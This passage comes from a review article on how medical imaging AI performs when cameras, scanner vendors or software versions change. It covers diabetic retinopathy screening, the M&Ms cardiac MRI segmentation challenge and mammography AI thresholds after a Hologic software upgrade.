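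A third study, *Assessment of Correlation Between Diabetic Retinopathy and Metabolic Biomarkers Using Artificial Intelligence* (Aydemir, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026), had a smaller rejection problem. It tested EyeCheckup, which its developers had optimised for all three cameras in the study. EyeCheckup missed 12 of 126 patients with referable disease on the handheld Aurora, 5 of 115 on a Canon tabletop camera and 5 of 104 on a Topcon. Sensitivity was therefore 90.5% on the Aurora and about 95% on the others, with overlapping intervals. Specificity was slightly higher on the Aurora, which would be expected if its images received somewhat lower scores at a fixed threshold. The patient groups only partly overlapped, with results for 875 people on the Aurora, 704 on the Canon and 585 on the Topcon.

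### Rebuilding a product for a new camera

A vendor can also adapt its software to a camera and then run a new trial. Digital Diagnostics did this with LumineticsCore, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised for use with a tabletop camera. The new version, LumineticsGo, is designed for the RetinaVue 700, a cheaper handheld camera with lower contrast and a smaller field of view. It uses one image per eye instead of two. The developers adapted both the software that checks image quality and the networks that detect particular types of lesion.

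*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) tested LumineticsGo on 626 people with diabetes at eight primary care sites in the United States. Staff with no experience of eye photography operated the camera after two hours of training. Certified photographers then took wide-field stereoscopic photographs and OCT scans of the same eyes, and expert graders used these images to make the reference diagnosis. LumineticsGo had a sensitivity of 81.5% and a specificity of 82.2% per patient, which met the trial's preset targets. The tabletop version had a sensitivity of 87.2% in an earlier trial, but with different patients.

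The graders also made separate readings from the handheld images alone. LumineticsGo had a per-eye sensitivity of 97.3% against those readings but 79.6% against the wide-field photographs and OCT scans, because the handheld images did not show all of the disease. The software missed 14 of 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease, and the graders missed the same 14 when they had only the handheld images. In most of these eyes, the lesions lay outside the camera's field.

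In any test of a new camera, graders who label only the images from that camera can't detect disease that it failed to capture. Kubin and colleagues used labels made this way, so their figures may overstate how much disease the products would find in practice.

Abràmoff and colleagues also emphasise that the software had higher sensitivity than the expert graders, who reached 67.2% on the handheld images. But the graders' specificity was 99.8%, compared with 88.4% for the software. Much of the software's advantage may come from flagging more eyes, so a comparison at equal specificity would be fairer.

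The team's main argument for the handheld camera is that it could reach more people. The proportion of all disease that a programme finds is roughly the sensitivity multiplied by the share of people tested and the share of those tested who get a usable result. If the share with a usable result is the same for both cameras, the handheld version has to test 1.07 times as many people to find as much disease (87.2/81.5). For example, if 20% of people with diabetes have referable disease, testing 1,000 of them with the tabletop version would find about 174 cases, and so would testing 1,070 with the handheld one. The argument is sound if clinics do test more people with the handheld camera, but the trial did not measure that.

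Digital Diagnostics funded the trial, and some authors are affiliated with that company or with Baxter, which makes the camera. The researchers registered their methods in advance, and an outside company ran the trial and kept the results from the sponsor until the data were final. These precautions limit the sponsor's influence on the results, but the sponsor could still influence what was tested.

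AEYE Health has also extended a product from a tabletop camera to a handheld one. Retinal Physician's *FDA clears AI device for portable diabetic retinopathy screening* gives the company's figures from two trials, with sensitivities of 92% to 93% and specificities of 89% to 94%. These look better than the figures for LumineticsGo, but such figures depend heavily on the reference diagnosis, as the gap between 97.3% and 79.6% in the LumineticsGo trial shows.

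### When the software refuses an image

Image quality can vary even with the same camera, because a dark room helps the pupils widen and an experienced operator focuses better. Poor quality is therefore a separate acquisition shift, and most products handle it by not grading the worst images.

In *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* (Srinivasan, Surya and colleagues, 2022), one algorithm read 19,408 images from eight types of tabletop camera in the Thai national screening programme. The proportion of ungradable images ranged from about 6% on a 12-megapixel camera to 43% on a 2-megapixel one. It was 22% on an 18-megapixel camera, so more pixels did not always mean fewer ungradable images. Sensitivity on gradable images was about 90% or higher on every camera, so reporting only that result would hide the large differences between cameras.

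The patients differed between cameras, so the cameras do not explain the whole range. Patients with ungradable images were older than the others, with an average age of 66 versus 58, and had worse eyesight. Excluding them leaves a group that is younger and easier to photograph.

Suppose that 1,000 people attend a screening programme and 100 of them have referable disease. The software rejects the images of 200 people, including 20 with the disease, and finds 76 of the 80 cases among the rest. Its published sensitivity would be 95%. If only 10 of the 20 rejected patients with the disease go to a follow-up appointment, the programme finds 86 of the 100 cases. If all 200 rejected patients go, it can find 96, but 180 people without referable disease have made an extra journey. A stricter quality check can make the software's results more accurate but leave more patients without a result.

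*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in eleven Thai clinics using a Google system. The system's quality threshold was often too strict for the images that nurses could take in busy clinics with limited resources. *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an MIT Technology Review article about the study, reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, many of which nurses had taken in poor light. Clinics told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't take time off work. Nurses spent time retaking or editing images, and some felt the rejected images showed no disease.

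The researchers changed the procedure during the study. Eye specialists began to review ungradable images alongside the patients' records, so these patients were no longer all referred automatically (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This saved some patients an unnecessary journey but used more of the specialists' already scarce time. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 patients in the same national programme, regional specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The programme referred 31.5% of the patients because of disease, poor eyesight or ungradable images.

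Researchers can also count refusals as errors. Abràmoff and colleagues did so for LumineticsGo, which gave no result for 9.4% of eyes. In their worst case, which counts every refused eye with disease as missed, sensitivity per eye falls from 79.6% to 64.5%. Refusals explain only part of that fall, because the 79.6% comes from a statistical resampling that gave more weight to severe disease, while the 64.5% is a plain count of 220 eyes out of 341. Without the refused eyes, the plain count would apparently be 220 out of 311, or 71%. In practice the product refers patients with ungradable images to an eye specialist, so their disease goes unfound only if they don't go or the specialist misses it.

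## Cardiac MRI segmentation on scanners from unseen vendors

Most of the retinal studies tested finished products, so the researchers could not choose which cameras' images the vendors used for training. In a 2020 cardiac MRI competition, the organisers chose which scanners' images entrants could train on and which stayed hidden, so the results show unusually clearly what happens when the scanner vendor changes.

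The task was segmentation, or outlining each structure in an image. Cardiologists use the outlines to calculate ejection fraction, the share of its blood that a ventricle (one of the heart's two main pumping chambers) pushes out with each beat. A ventricle that holds 150 ml when full and 60 ml after contracting has an ejection fraction of (150 − 60)/150, or 60%. A typical scan has ten or more slices through the heart, and someone working by hand has to outline each slice twice, once with the heart full and once with it contracted.

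### The M&Ms challenge

Campello, Gkontra and colleagues (2021) describe the M&Ms competition in *Multi-Centre, Multi-Vendor and Multi-Disease Cardiac Segmentation*. They collected 375 scans, taken on Siemens, Philips, GE and Canon scanners, from six hospitals in Spain, Germany and Canada. An expert at each hospital outlined the left ventricle, the right ventricle and the myocardium (here, the muscular wall of the left ventricle). Four researchers then revised all the outlines using one set of rules to reduce annotation shift between the hospitals.

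Entrants received 75 labelled Siemens scans, 75 labelled Philips scans, 25 unlabelled GE scans and no Canon scans. The final test had 40 scans from each of the four vendors. The organisers ran the entrants' programs themselves, so no team saw the test images. The rules banned outside data and pretrained networks.

Before the final test, each team could submit its model up to seven times for scoring on 40 other scans, ten of them from Canon. A team could have used those scores to choose between versions of its model, although it never saw the images.

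To choose the training vendors, the organisers first trained a small network on each vendor's scans and tested it on scans from all four. Networks trained on Siemens scans did fairly well on the other vendors' scans, while those trained on Philips scans did poorly, so the organisers gave entrants training scans from both. A different pair of vendors might have produced different results.

To rank the teams, the organisers combined each measure, M, across the vendors:

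M = (1/6)M_Siemens + (1/6)M_Philips + (1/3)M_GE + (1/3)M_Canon

Vendors with no labelled training scans made up two thirds of the weight in each team's result. The winning team's average Dice scores for the four vendors were 0.889, 0.893, 0.876 and 0.876, which gives a weighted score of 0.881. The organisers calculated a weighted score for each of several measures of overlap and distance, put each on a scale from 0 to 1 across the teams, and averaged them.

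### Results by vendor

Fourteen teams submitted a model and published their method. The table shows seven of these models, along with a plain U-Net, a standard network for outlining medical images, which the organisers trained without data augmentation. The Dice scores are averages over the three structures. Campello and colleagues calculated the percentage changes by comparing each structure's score with its score on the familiar vendors (Siemens and Philips), then averaging the three results.

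| Final place | Familiar vendors | GE | Canon | Change on GE | Change on Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.876 | 0.876 | −1.7% | −1.6% |
| 5 | 0.876 | 0.842 | 0.868 | −3.8% | −0.8% |
| 7 | 0.858 | 0.852 | 0.859 | −0.7% | +0.1% |
| 9 | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.837 | +0.5% | +1.0% |
| 10 | 0.853 | 0.802 | 0.846 | −6.1% | −0.8% |
| 13 | 0.797 | 0.817 | 0.701 | +2.5% | −12.1% |
| 14 | 0.742 | 0.755 | 0.377 | +2.3% | −50.9% |
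| Plain U-Net | 0.870 | 0.818 | 0.859 | −6.0% | −1.3% |

The winner's score fell by less than 2% on either new vendor. The last-placed team lost half its score on Canon, where its Dice score for the right ventricle was 0.15, but did slightly better on GE than on the familiar vendors. A small loss does not by itself show that a model is accurate. The ninth-placed team's score did not fall on the new vendors, but its outlines were worse than the winner's on all four vendors.

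A team's loss in performance on one new vendor did not predict its loss on the other. Across all 14 teams, the Spearman rank correlation between the change on GE and the change on Canon was about −0.1. The tenth-placed team lost 6.1% on GE and 0.8% on Canon, while the thirteenth gained on GE and lost heavily on Canon.

A team's score on the familiar vendors predicted its score on Canon much better, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Miller and colleagues found a similar pattern for photographs. Among the seven teams with the highest scores on the familiar vendors, the correlation was only 0.61, although seven teams are too few to measure it well. Scores on familiar vendors were therefore useful for identifying weak models but less reliable for choosing among the good ones.

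Campello and colleagues report that accuracy was lowest and most variable at hospitals from which teams had no images, and somewhat better where they had unlabelled images. This is only weak evidence that the 25 unlabelled GE scans helped, because the typical team lost about as much on GE (a median of 2.0%) as on Canon (2.4%). The main difference was that four teams lost 8% or more on Canon.

One of those four used no data augmentation. The other three created training images in new styles but had no Canon images to imitate, which may explain how the last two teams gained on GE while failing on Canon. But the fifth-placed team also generated images with a neural network and lost 0.8% on Canon, so the technique does not always fail on a vendor missing from the training data.

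New vendors explain only a small part of the gap in accuracy between M&Ms and ACDC, an earlier challenge with 150 patients from one French hospital. The best ACDC method had an average Dice score of 0.93, compared with 0.88 for the M&Ms winner, which scored only 0.89 even on the two familiar vendors. Campello and colleagues attribute the gap to the mixture of hospitals in M&Ms, though they add that the sizes of the training sets may also have contributed.

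### Two Siemens hospitals

All the Siemens training scans came from one hospital in Barcelona, which used a 1.5-tesla MAGNETOM Avanto. The Siemens test scans came from that hospital and from one in Montreal, which used a 3-tesla MAGNETOM Skyra. The teams' models were less accurate on the Montreal scans, though the vendor was the same. Results were similar for two hospitals that both used the Philips Achieva and supplied training scans.

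The vendor name "Siemens" therefore describes only roughly how a scan was made. Campello and colleagues blame the different scanner model and field strength, together with the lack of training scans from Montreal. The patients also differed. Only 3 of the 29 people scanned in Montreal were healthy volunteers, compared with 22 of 96 at the Barcelona hospital, and about half of the Montreal group had diseases outside the study's main categories. The comparison shows that images from a familiar vendor can still differ from the training images, but it can't separate the effect of field strength from the other differences.

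The Montreal scans also affect the main results because they made up 24 of the 40 Siemens test scans. Part of the "familiar" score therefore came from a hospital and a scanner model that no team had trained on. This probably lowered the familiar scores and made the losses on GE and Canon look smaller than they would have against a baseline of only familiar hospitals and scanner models.

All the Canon scans came from one clinic in Barcelona, which had its own protocol and mix of patients. Their pixels were 0.85 mm wide on average, the smallest in the dataset. A drop in performance on Canon scans could therefore be due to the scanner or to the clinic. The same is true of GE, whose scans all came from one other Barcelona hospital. To separate the effect of the vendor from that of the hospital, the organisers would have needed several hospitals for each vendor, or the same patients scanned on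 more than one machine.

Later researchers may not be able to repeat even the Siemens comparison. *Deformable Image Registration for Self-supervised Cardiac Phase Detection* (2025) describes the M&Ms data as 345 scans from five hospitals in Spain and Germany, which suggests that the version now in use lacks the Montreal scans.

### How the winning method worked

The top three teams all built on nnU-Net, a program that automatically sets up a U-Net for a new dataset, and all used heavy data augmentation. They rotated, flipped, stretched and bent the training images. They also changed the images' brightness, contrast, blur and noise, which imitates some differences between scanners without altering the anatomy.

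None of the three used domain adaptation, a family of methods meant to remove differences between vendors. The teams in fourth, sixth and tenth place did, for example by training a network to remove signs of which scanner had made the image. Campello and colleagues conclude that domain adaptation did no better than thorough augmentation. However, the teams also used different networks, so their results don't isolate the effect of domain adaptation.

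The organisers also ran a simpler version of nnU-Net, with fewer kinds of augmentation, as a baseline. It averaged 0.867 on the familiar vendors and 0.856 on Canon. The winner beat it by 0.024 on the familiar vendors and 0.020 on Canon, so on Canon at least, the winner's advantage came from drawing better outlines in general. Its lead on GE was slightly larger, at 0.032.

Full, Isensee and colleagues (2020) describe their winning model in *Studying Robustness of Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift in cardiac MRI*. It was an ensemble of ten networks, five reading single slices (2D) and five reading the whole stack (3D), each trained on a different 80% of the labelled patients. They also replaced nnU-Net's usual instance normalization with batch normalization. Both methods rescale the signals inside a network to keep them in a stable range. Instance normalization uses the mean and spread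 of the image being processed, while batch normalization uses those of a group of training images and, after training, applies fixed averages to every new image.

To choose these settings, Full and colleagues trained networks on 50 patients from one vendor and tested them on 25 patients from each vendor. With basic augmentation (moderate scaling, rotation and flipping), a network trained on Siemens scans scored 0.89 on Siemens and 0.84 on Philips, while one trained on Philips scans scored 0.90 on Philips but only 0.61 on Siemens. A developer who tested only on the training vendor would not have seen these drops.

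Training on Philips scans without augmentation gave a score of 0.16 on Siemens scans. The change of vendor explains only part of this low score, since the networks without augmentation scored only about 0.64 even on scans from the vendors they were trained on. The organisers' plain U-Net also had no augmentation but scored far higher, probably in part because it was trained on more patients.

Stronger augmentation did not solve the problem by itself. In two set-ups that went beyond the basic one, the score from Philips to Siemens was slightly lower, at 0.59 and 0.57. Full and colleagues then varied augmentation and normalization together, training on 60 Philips patients and testing on 15 Siemens patients:

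| Augmentation | Normalization | 2D network | 3D network |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net default | Instance | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Heavy | Instance | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| nnU-Net default | Batch | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Heavy | Batch | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Batch normalization accounted for most of the improvement in the 2D network, while the 3D network needed both changes. This is a little surprising, because instance normalization removes differences in overall contrast from each image and so might be expected to work better on a new scanner. Full and colleagues do not explain the result. They tested on only 15 patients and mention no repeat runs with other random seeds, although identically trained networks can give different results on unfamiliar images. Still, the improvement appeared in both types of network. They did not measure how much the ensemble added.

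### Why one direction was harder

Full and colleagues say they cannot predict which vendor a model will transfer to, or explain why models transferred more easily from Siemens to Philips than the reverse. A lack of hospital variety is unlikely to be the cause, since the Philips training scans came from two hospitals and the Siemens scans from one.

Differences between the patients may explain part of the gap between vendors. At the Barcelona hospital that supplied the Siemens training scans, 37 of 96 people had dilated cardiomyopathy, in which the heart is enlarged, compared with only 5 of 125 at the two Philips hospitals. A network trained on Philips scans would therefore have had few examples of enlarged hearts to learn from before it was tested on Siemens scans. However, batch normalization raised the 2D score from 0.63 to 0.80 without adding any patients, so the mix of diseases can hardly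 explain most of the gap. How the network handled the appearance of the images seems to have mattered more.

The most dependable remedy was to add patients from the unseen vendor to the training set. When Full and colleagues added Siemens patients to the Philips training set, accuracy on Siemens scans rose until about 15 had been added and then levelled off, and the difference between the two directions of transfer disappeared. Accuracy on Philips scans did not fall. In another experiment, networks trained on 25 patients from each vendor did almost as well on each vendor's scans as networks trained on 50 patients from that vendor.

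A hospital with a new scanner may therefore do better to outline 15 local scans than to use a more complicated training method. The figure of 15 comes from one pair of vendors and could be higher for another. The hospital would also need more labelled scans to check the result.

### What later challenges held out

The organisers ran a second competition, M&Ms-2, in 2021. Its proposal, *Multi-Disease, Multi-View & Multi-Center Right Ventricular Segmentation in Cardiac MRI (M&Ms-2)*, moves the focus to diseases of the right ventricle, which is more irregular in shape than the left and harder to outline. *Deep Learning Segmentation of the Right Ventricle in Cardiac MRI* (Martín-Isla, Campello and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 360 people scanned on nine scanner models from Siemens, Philips and GE.

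M&Ms-2 kept two diseases out of training but included every vendor in the test set. The five best teams had an average Dice score of 0.922 on the standard slices, with a standard deviation of only 0.011 between scanners. This is good evidence that one model can handle many scanners it was trained on, but it provides no evidence about scanners from a new vendor. Martín-Isla and colleagues also found no substantial difference between 1.5- and 3-tesla scans, but the test set had only five 3-tesla scans, too few to weigh against the Montreal result.

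The three hospitals in M&Ms-2 had all contributed to M&Ms, and each supplied scans from the same vendor both times, so combining the two datasets does not separate the effect of vendor from that of hospital. If a model is trained on one dataset and tested on the other, the test scans may also come from hospitals, and often scanners, that were in the training data.

M&Ms-2 also shows that a model with a high Dice score can still misestimate ejection fraction. The winning team scored 0.934 with the heart full and 0.910 with it contracted, but its ejection fraction for the right ventricle was wrong by at least 10 percentage points in 19 of 160 patients. The ninth-placed team made errors that large in only 12. The M&Ms paper does not report such errors by vendor, so it is unclear how a 1.6% loss on Canon would affect a patient's diagnosis.

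The CMRxRecon2025 challenge tests reconstruction, an earlier step in which a model computes an image from incomplete k-space data so that the patient can spend less time in the scanner. *SDUM* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes its tests on new hospitals, new diseases, 5-tesla scanners and children. The paper's model led on all four, with a structural similarity of 0.88 to 0.91, where 1 means the image is identical to one made from complete data. The challenge does not score segmentation, and a segmentation model could still make errors on a reconstruction that looks accurate.

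*CRUNet-MR-Univ* (Lyu, Staring and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence on vendor labels, with its model's results broken down by hospital and scanner. Similarity ranged from 0.727 to 0.820 across four Siemens scanner models and from 0.727 to 0.861 across all vendors, so much of the variation was within Siemens. For one United Imaging scanner model, used at two hospitals, similarity was 0.785 at one and 0.823 at the other. Because the scanner was nominally the same, the difference must come from something else, such as the local settings, the types of scan or the patients.

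### Newer models and public test data

The organisers released the M&Ms data publicly after the challenge. The data are useful for training, but as a result, a model tested on Canon scans may already have been trained on scans from that vendor.

CineMA is a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. In *A versatile foundation model for cine cardiac magnetic resonance image analysis tasks*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2025) pretrained it on scans of 74,916 people from the UK Biobank, a large health study. They then fine-tuned it on part of M&Ms and tested it on the rest. CineMA had an average Dice score of 0.873, compared with 0.860 for an ordinary U-Net. On M&Ms-2, CineMA scored 0.892 and the U-Net scored 0.880.

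These are in-distribution tests, and Fu and colleagues do not report results by vendor. CineMA's 0.873 is below the 2020 winner's 0.881, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because only the older one gives extra weight to unfamiliar vendors. Fu and colleagues left out nnU-Net because, they say, its automatic tuning would make a fair comparison hard. They trained each model with three random seeds but report only averages, so it is unclear whether the copies diverged.

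Their tests on two outside datasets, Kaggle and Rescan, are more informative. The table gives the average error in left ventricular ejection fraction, in percentage points, for models fine-tuned on either ACDC or M&Ms.

| Model | Fine-tuned or trained on | Error on Kaggle | Error on Rescan |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | ACDC | 6.2 | 9.5 |
| CineMA | ACDC | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| U-Net | M&Ms | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| CineMA | M&Ms | 3.9 | 4.1 |

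On Rescan, training the U-Net on M&Ms instead of ACDC cut its error by more than half. Pretraining helped much less, and made no real difference when the training set was M&Ms. On Kaggle, the two changes helped about equally. The gain from M&Ms fits Full and colleagues' finding that a mixture of vendors in training is valuable. But M&Ms also has more patients than ACDC and a different range of diseases, so the mixture of vendors may not explain the whole gain.

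Other researchers train on ACDC and test on M&Ms. *Balancing Fidelity, Utility, and Privacy in Synthetic Cardiac MRI Generation* (2026) lists ACDC as a Siemens dataset and M&Ms as a benchmark for generalization across vendors. However, a third of the original M&Ms scans also came from Siemens machines, so an average over all of M&Ms mixes results from unseen vendors with results from Siemens. The training and test patients also come from different hospitals and countries.

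*PULSE* (Ghouse, Alsharqi and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of test for a model that outlines the heart and also suggests a diagnosis. It gives an average Dice score of 80.7% on ACDC and 74.8% on M&Ms, but its scores for the three structures on M&Ms average 78.8%, which would reduce the loss from about six points to two. The paper also gives the number of test patients as 20 in one place and 160 in another, and identifies the larger group as M&Ms-2. It doesn't report results by vendor, so it provides little evidence about whether newer models have solved the problem.

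Two papers from December 2025 set up the test more carefully. *PathCo-LatticE* (2025) trains on ACDC and states that no M&Ms scans were used to train or choose the model. *Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization* (2025) treats the GE, Philips and Siemens scans in the M&Ms-2 test set as separate targets, so an average can't hide a failure on one vendor. However, its models are trained on a different type of heart scan, so the vendor is not the only difference between the training and test scans.

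*The MYOSAIQ Challenge* (2026) used scans of heart-attack scars from 16 hospitals and three vendors, which would have allowed a larger vendor test. Its analysis of generalization instead compares 3D and 2D scanning techniques, both of which were in the training set. The models performed well on the 2D scans even though these made up only 14% of the training data. This is encouraging for rare scan types, but it doesn't show how the models would perform on a scan type or vendor that was missing from the training data.

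Pretraining makes leakage harder to rule out. *Project Imaging-X* (2026) surveys more than 1,000 open medical image datasets that developers could use to build foundation models, and it cites both M&Ms and M&Ms-2. A developer who pretrains on such a large collection may include Canon scans by accident. Pretraining often needs no labels, so a model could become familiar with the scanner even without the experts' outlines.

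Researchers can still use M&Ms for a fair test if they remove every scan from one vendor before training and can list all the data used to pretrain the network. If a model's training data is undisclosed, they would need new scans that have never been public, and would have to run the model themselves, as the M&Ms organisers did in 2020.

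## Mammography AI across vendors, software versions and tomosynthesis

A cardiologist can usually see when a program has outlined the heart badly, but errors in mammography products are harder to spot because a wrong score looks like any other score. The product recalls too many healthy women if a new machine raises every score, and misses cancers if the machine lowers them.

### How a machine turns an exposure into a mammogram

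During a mammogram, a paddle presses the breast flat and a detector measures how much of the X-ray beam passes through. The vendor's software corrects for uneven sensitivity across the detector and adjusts the brightness near the skin, where the breast is thinner. It then cleans up and sharpens the image for human readers. Each vendor does this in its own way, which is one reason images look different from vendor to vendor.

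A common way to sharpen an image is to compare each point with the average of its surroundings and exaggerate the difference. Suppose a speck of calcium has a brightness of 110 and the tissue around it has 100. Software that adds half the difference shows the speck at 115, and software that adds all of it shows it at 120. The speck stands out a third more in the second image, but so does any random noise of the same size.

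Clinics can also change the exposure. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) expanded their earlier UK survey to 498 machines and found that 8 of 43 Siemens Inspiration machines used 150% of the standard dose. If the noise comes mainly from the random arrival of X-rays, relative noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the dose, so these images would have about 18% less relative noise than images at the standard dose. They also followed 26 Hologic machines from 2011 to 2024 and found between two and six software versions in use at any one time. They did not measure how any of these differences affected an AI product's scores.

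### A software upgrade in Grampian

The clearest evidence that an upgrade can disrupt a mammography product comes from NHS Grampian, the health service for the Aberdeen area of Scotland. Researchers there ran Kheiron Medical Technologies' product Mia on the stored mammograms of 55,916 women who attended routine screening between April 2016 and March 2019. All five of the service's machines were Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from Hologic and three other vendors but had not evaluated it on this model.

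Mia's scores run from 0 to 1, and Kheiron had set the threshold at 0.1117. At that threshold Mia flagged 47.7% of the women, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Its AUC was 0.95, so it ranked the women well, but the threshold was far too low for these machines.

The researchers gave Kheiron a sample of local examinations with known outcomes, including 200 women with cancer, and the company raised the threshold to 0.2938. A second problem then became visible. On four of the machines, the share of women flagged jumped when Hologic's software was upgraded, on different dates. Mia, which had not changed, flagged between 8.3% and 13.2% of women a month on the old software and between 23.8% and 38.6% on the new. A change in the patients is unlikely to explain this, because it would have had to coincide with the upgrade on each machine. The human readers' recall rates stayed about the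 same.

Kheiron then set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. The table shows the results for 45,444 examinations that the company had not used to set the thresholds.

| Reader | Women flagged | Cancers flagged, of 303 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, original threshold | 48.3% | 298 | 52.1% |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 13.0% | 277 | 87.6% |
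| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 | 95.2% |

The new thresholds would have spared about 16,000 women a recall but missed 21 more cancers. Mia still flagged more than twice as many women as the first reader. The comparison favours the human readers somewhat, because the table counts only cancers that routine screening found. Another 138 women were diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds, and Mia flagged 47 of them on their earlier mammograms.

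It is unclear which change in the upgrade caused the jump. The image files recorded a change from version 1.7 to 1.8, but Mackenzie and colleagues identify the upgrade as version 1.10. Hologic's notes for that version list a higher dose for breasts up to 50 mm thick and an optional change to the skin line. Mackenzie and colleagues also say the upgrade changed image sharpness in a way that people could hardly see.

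### Why AUC can miss the fault

Suppose that healthy women's scores follow a bell curve and 5% are above the threshold, which is then 1.645 standard deviations above the average. If a new machine raises every score by half a standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.145 standard deviations above the new average, and 12.6% of healthy women score above it.

Now suppose the scores of women with cancer have the same spread but average 2.5 standard deviations higher. The table shows what happens if a new machine shifts all the scores up or down while the threshold stays the same.

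| Change in every score | Healthy women flagged | Cancers flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation lower | 1.6% | 64% | 0.96 |
| None | 5.0% | 80% | 0.96 |
| Half a standard deviation higher | 12.6% | 91% | 0.96 |

The women's ranking does not change, so a stress test that reports only AUC would miss both faults. By the same arithmetic, if the share of women flagged rises from 10% to 30%, roughly as it did in Grampian, the shift is about three quarters of a standard deviation.

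AUC can also mislead when a test set mixes vendors. In the Swedish data behind *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, three AI systems appeared to rank women better when the researchers took the cancers from Philips machines and the healthy women from GE machines, and worse when they swapped the vendors. In the invented example, if only the cancers came from a machine whose images score half a standard deviation higher, the AUC would rise from 0.96 to 0.98. If only the healthy women came from that machine, the AUC would fall to 0.92.

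### Good ranking with the wrong threshold

A Google system had a similar problem in English screening services. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested it on stored mammograms from 115,973 women. Its performance was essentially the same on Hologic, Siemens and GE machines. But comparing only vendors would have missed a difference within Hologic, where the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions, the machine used in Grampian, and 6.3% of those imaged on the older Lorad Selenia.

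The team, which included Google employees, then ran the system live at 12 London sites without affecting patients' care. They had chosen its thresholds using images from around 2016, and by 2023 those thresholds were too low. The system flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. Its AUC was still 0.98, the same as on the stored images. Newer machines probably explain part of the change, but the patients and the readers' habits had also changed.

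Other researchers have found little difference between vendors. In the Australian study *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, a research model called GMIC had a sensitivity and specificity above 90% on images from several manufacturers. In *Robust breast cancer detection in mammography and digital breast tomosynthesis*, Lotter, Diab and colleagues (2019) trained a model mainly on British and American images and tested it at a hospital in China. Its AUC was 0.971, or 0.956 after they adjusted for the larger tumours there. These results suggest that a model's ranking of cases can carry over to new places, although AUC doesn't measure whether a threshold would.

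Sharma and Ng (2023) concluded that Mia could work across different equipment, screening programmes and countries. Ng worked for Kheiron, but their conclusion is compatible with the Grampian results if a site can adjust the threshold. Blum and colleagues cite the same work to support setting a threshold for each device.

The poor results on Philips machines in St. Gallen may also be mostly a threshold problem. Women with screen-detected cancer had a median score of 28 on the Philips machines and about 75 on the others, but healthy women scored lower on the Philips machines too. With a separate threshold for each device, the product still found fewer cancers on the Philips machines than on the Siemens machines (77.1% compared with 87.8%), but it also wrongly flagged fewer healthy women (8.0% compared with 12.4%).

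If the scores followed bell curves of equal spread, a threshold that allowed 12.4% false alarms on the Philips machines would have found about 84% of the cancers, leaving a gap of about one cancer in 35. This rough estimate suggests that the AI may have ranked mammograms from the Philips machines nearly as well as those from the others. Blum and colleagues are more pessimistic and suggest that a programme may need to stop using AI on some devices.

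### When the ranking gets worse

To separate the two problems, a tester can set the threshold on each device to give the same false alarm rate, then compare sensitivity. If sensitivity still differs greatly, the model ranks women less well on one of the devices, and a new threshold can't restore both sensitivity and specificity.

*External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation* tested models from an international competition at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Developers had trained the models on mammograms from women in Washington state, and the models had already passed a test in Sweden. The researchers set the models' thresholds to match the specificity of the UCLA radiologists, 93.0%. The individual models found 40.1% to 52.7% of cancers, while the radiologists found 82.6%. The UCLA patients were more diverse than those in the earlier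 datasets, so differences between mammography machines may not be the main cause of the models' low detection rates.

Some research models have done even worse. *BreastNet18* summarises a 2020 experiment in which a team led by Wang tested six networks on datasets not used to train them. The AUCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.65, so the best network was only moderately better than chance. The training images included digitised film mammograms, which can look very different from modern digital ones. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, every model did worse on outside data, with an average fall in AUC of 0.12.

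A lower score on a new dataset doesn't always mean that the model handles the change badly. *Robustness of Deep Networks for Mammography* reports that AUC fell from 0.85 on a selected part of the public CBIS-DDSM collection to 0.7 on the whole collection, but the selected part may have been easier.

Both problems can occur together. The three systems in the Swedish data ranked women significantly better on Philips images than on GE images, although the women were similar. Using a threshold set on Philips images for GE images also reduced cancer detection by 13% to 33%. Ranking differed even between two regions that both used GE machines, probably because the machines were different models with different software versions.

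Adding training images can help with poor ranking, but *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) reports that adding cancers from outside datasets made a screening model worse. The researchers had rescaled the brightness of every image to the same range, so a simple difference in brightness is unlikely to explain the result.

### Tomosynthesis and synthetic images

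Digital breast tomosynthesis changes the image more than a new vendor or a software upgrade does. The X-ray tube moves in an arc above the breast and takes a series of low-dose exposures. Software combines them into a stack of thin slices, so tissue above or below a tumour is less likely to hide it. According to Dahlblom, Dustler and colleagues (2022), in *Breast cancer screening with digital breast tomosynthesis*, tomosynthesis can reveal more cancers than ordinary mammography but can also add substantially to radiologists' work.

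Many machines also compute a synthetic 2D image from the stack, and clinics use it alongside an ordinary mammogram or instead of one. It looks like a mammogram, but its texture and the prominence of small bright spots depend partly on how the vendor's software combines the slices.

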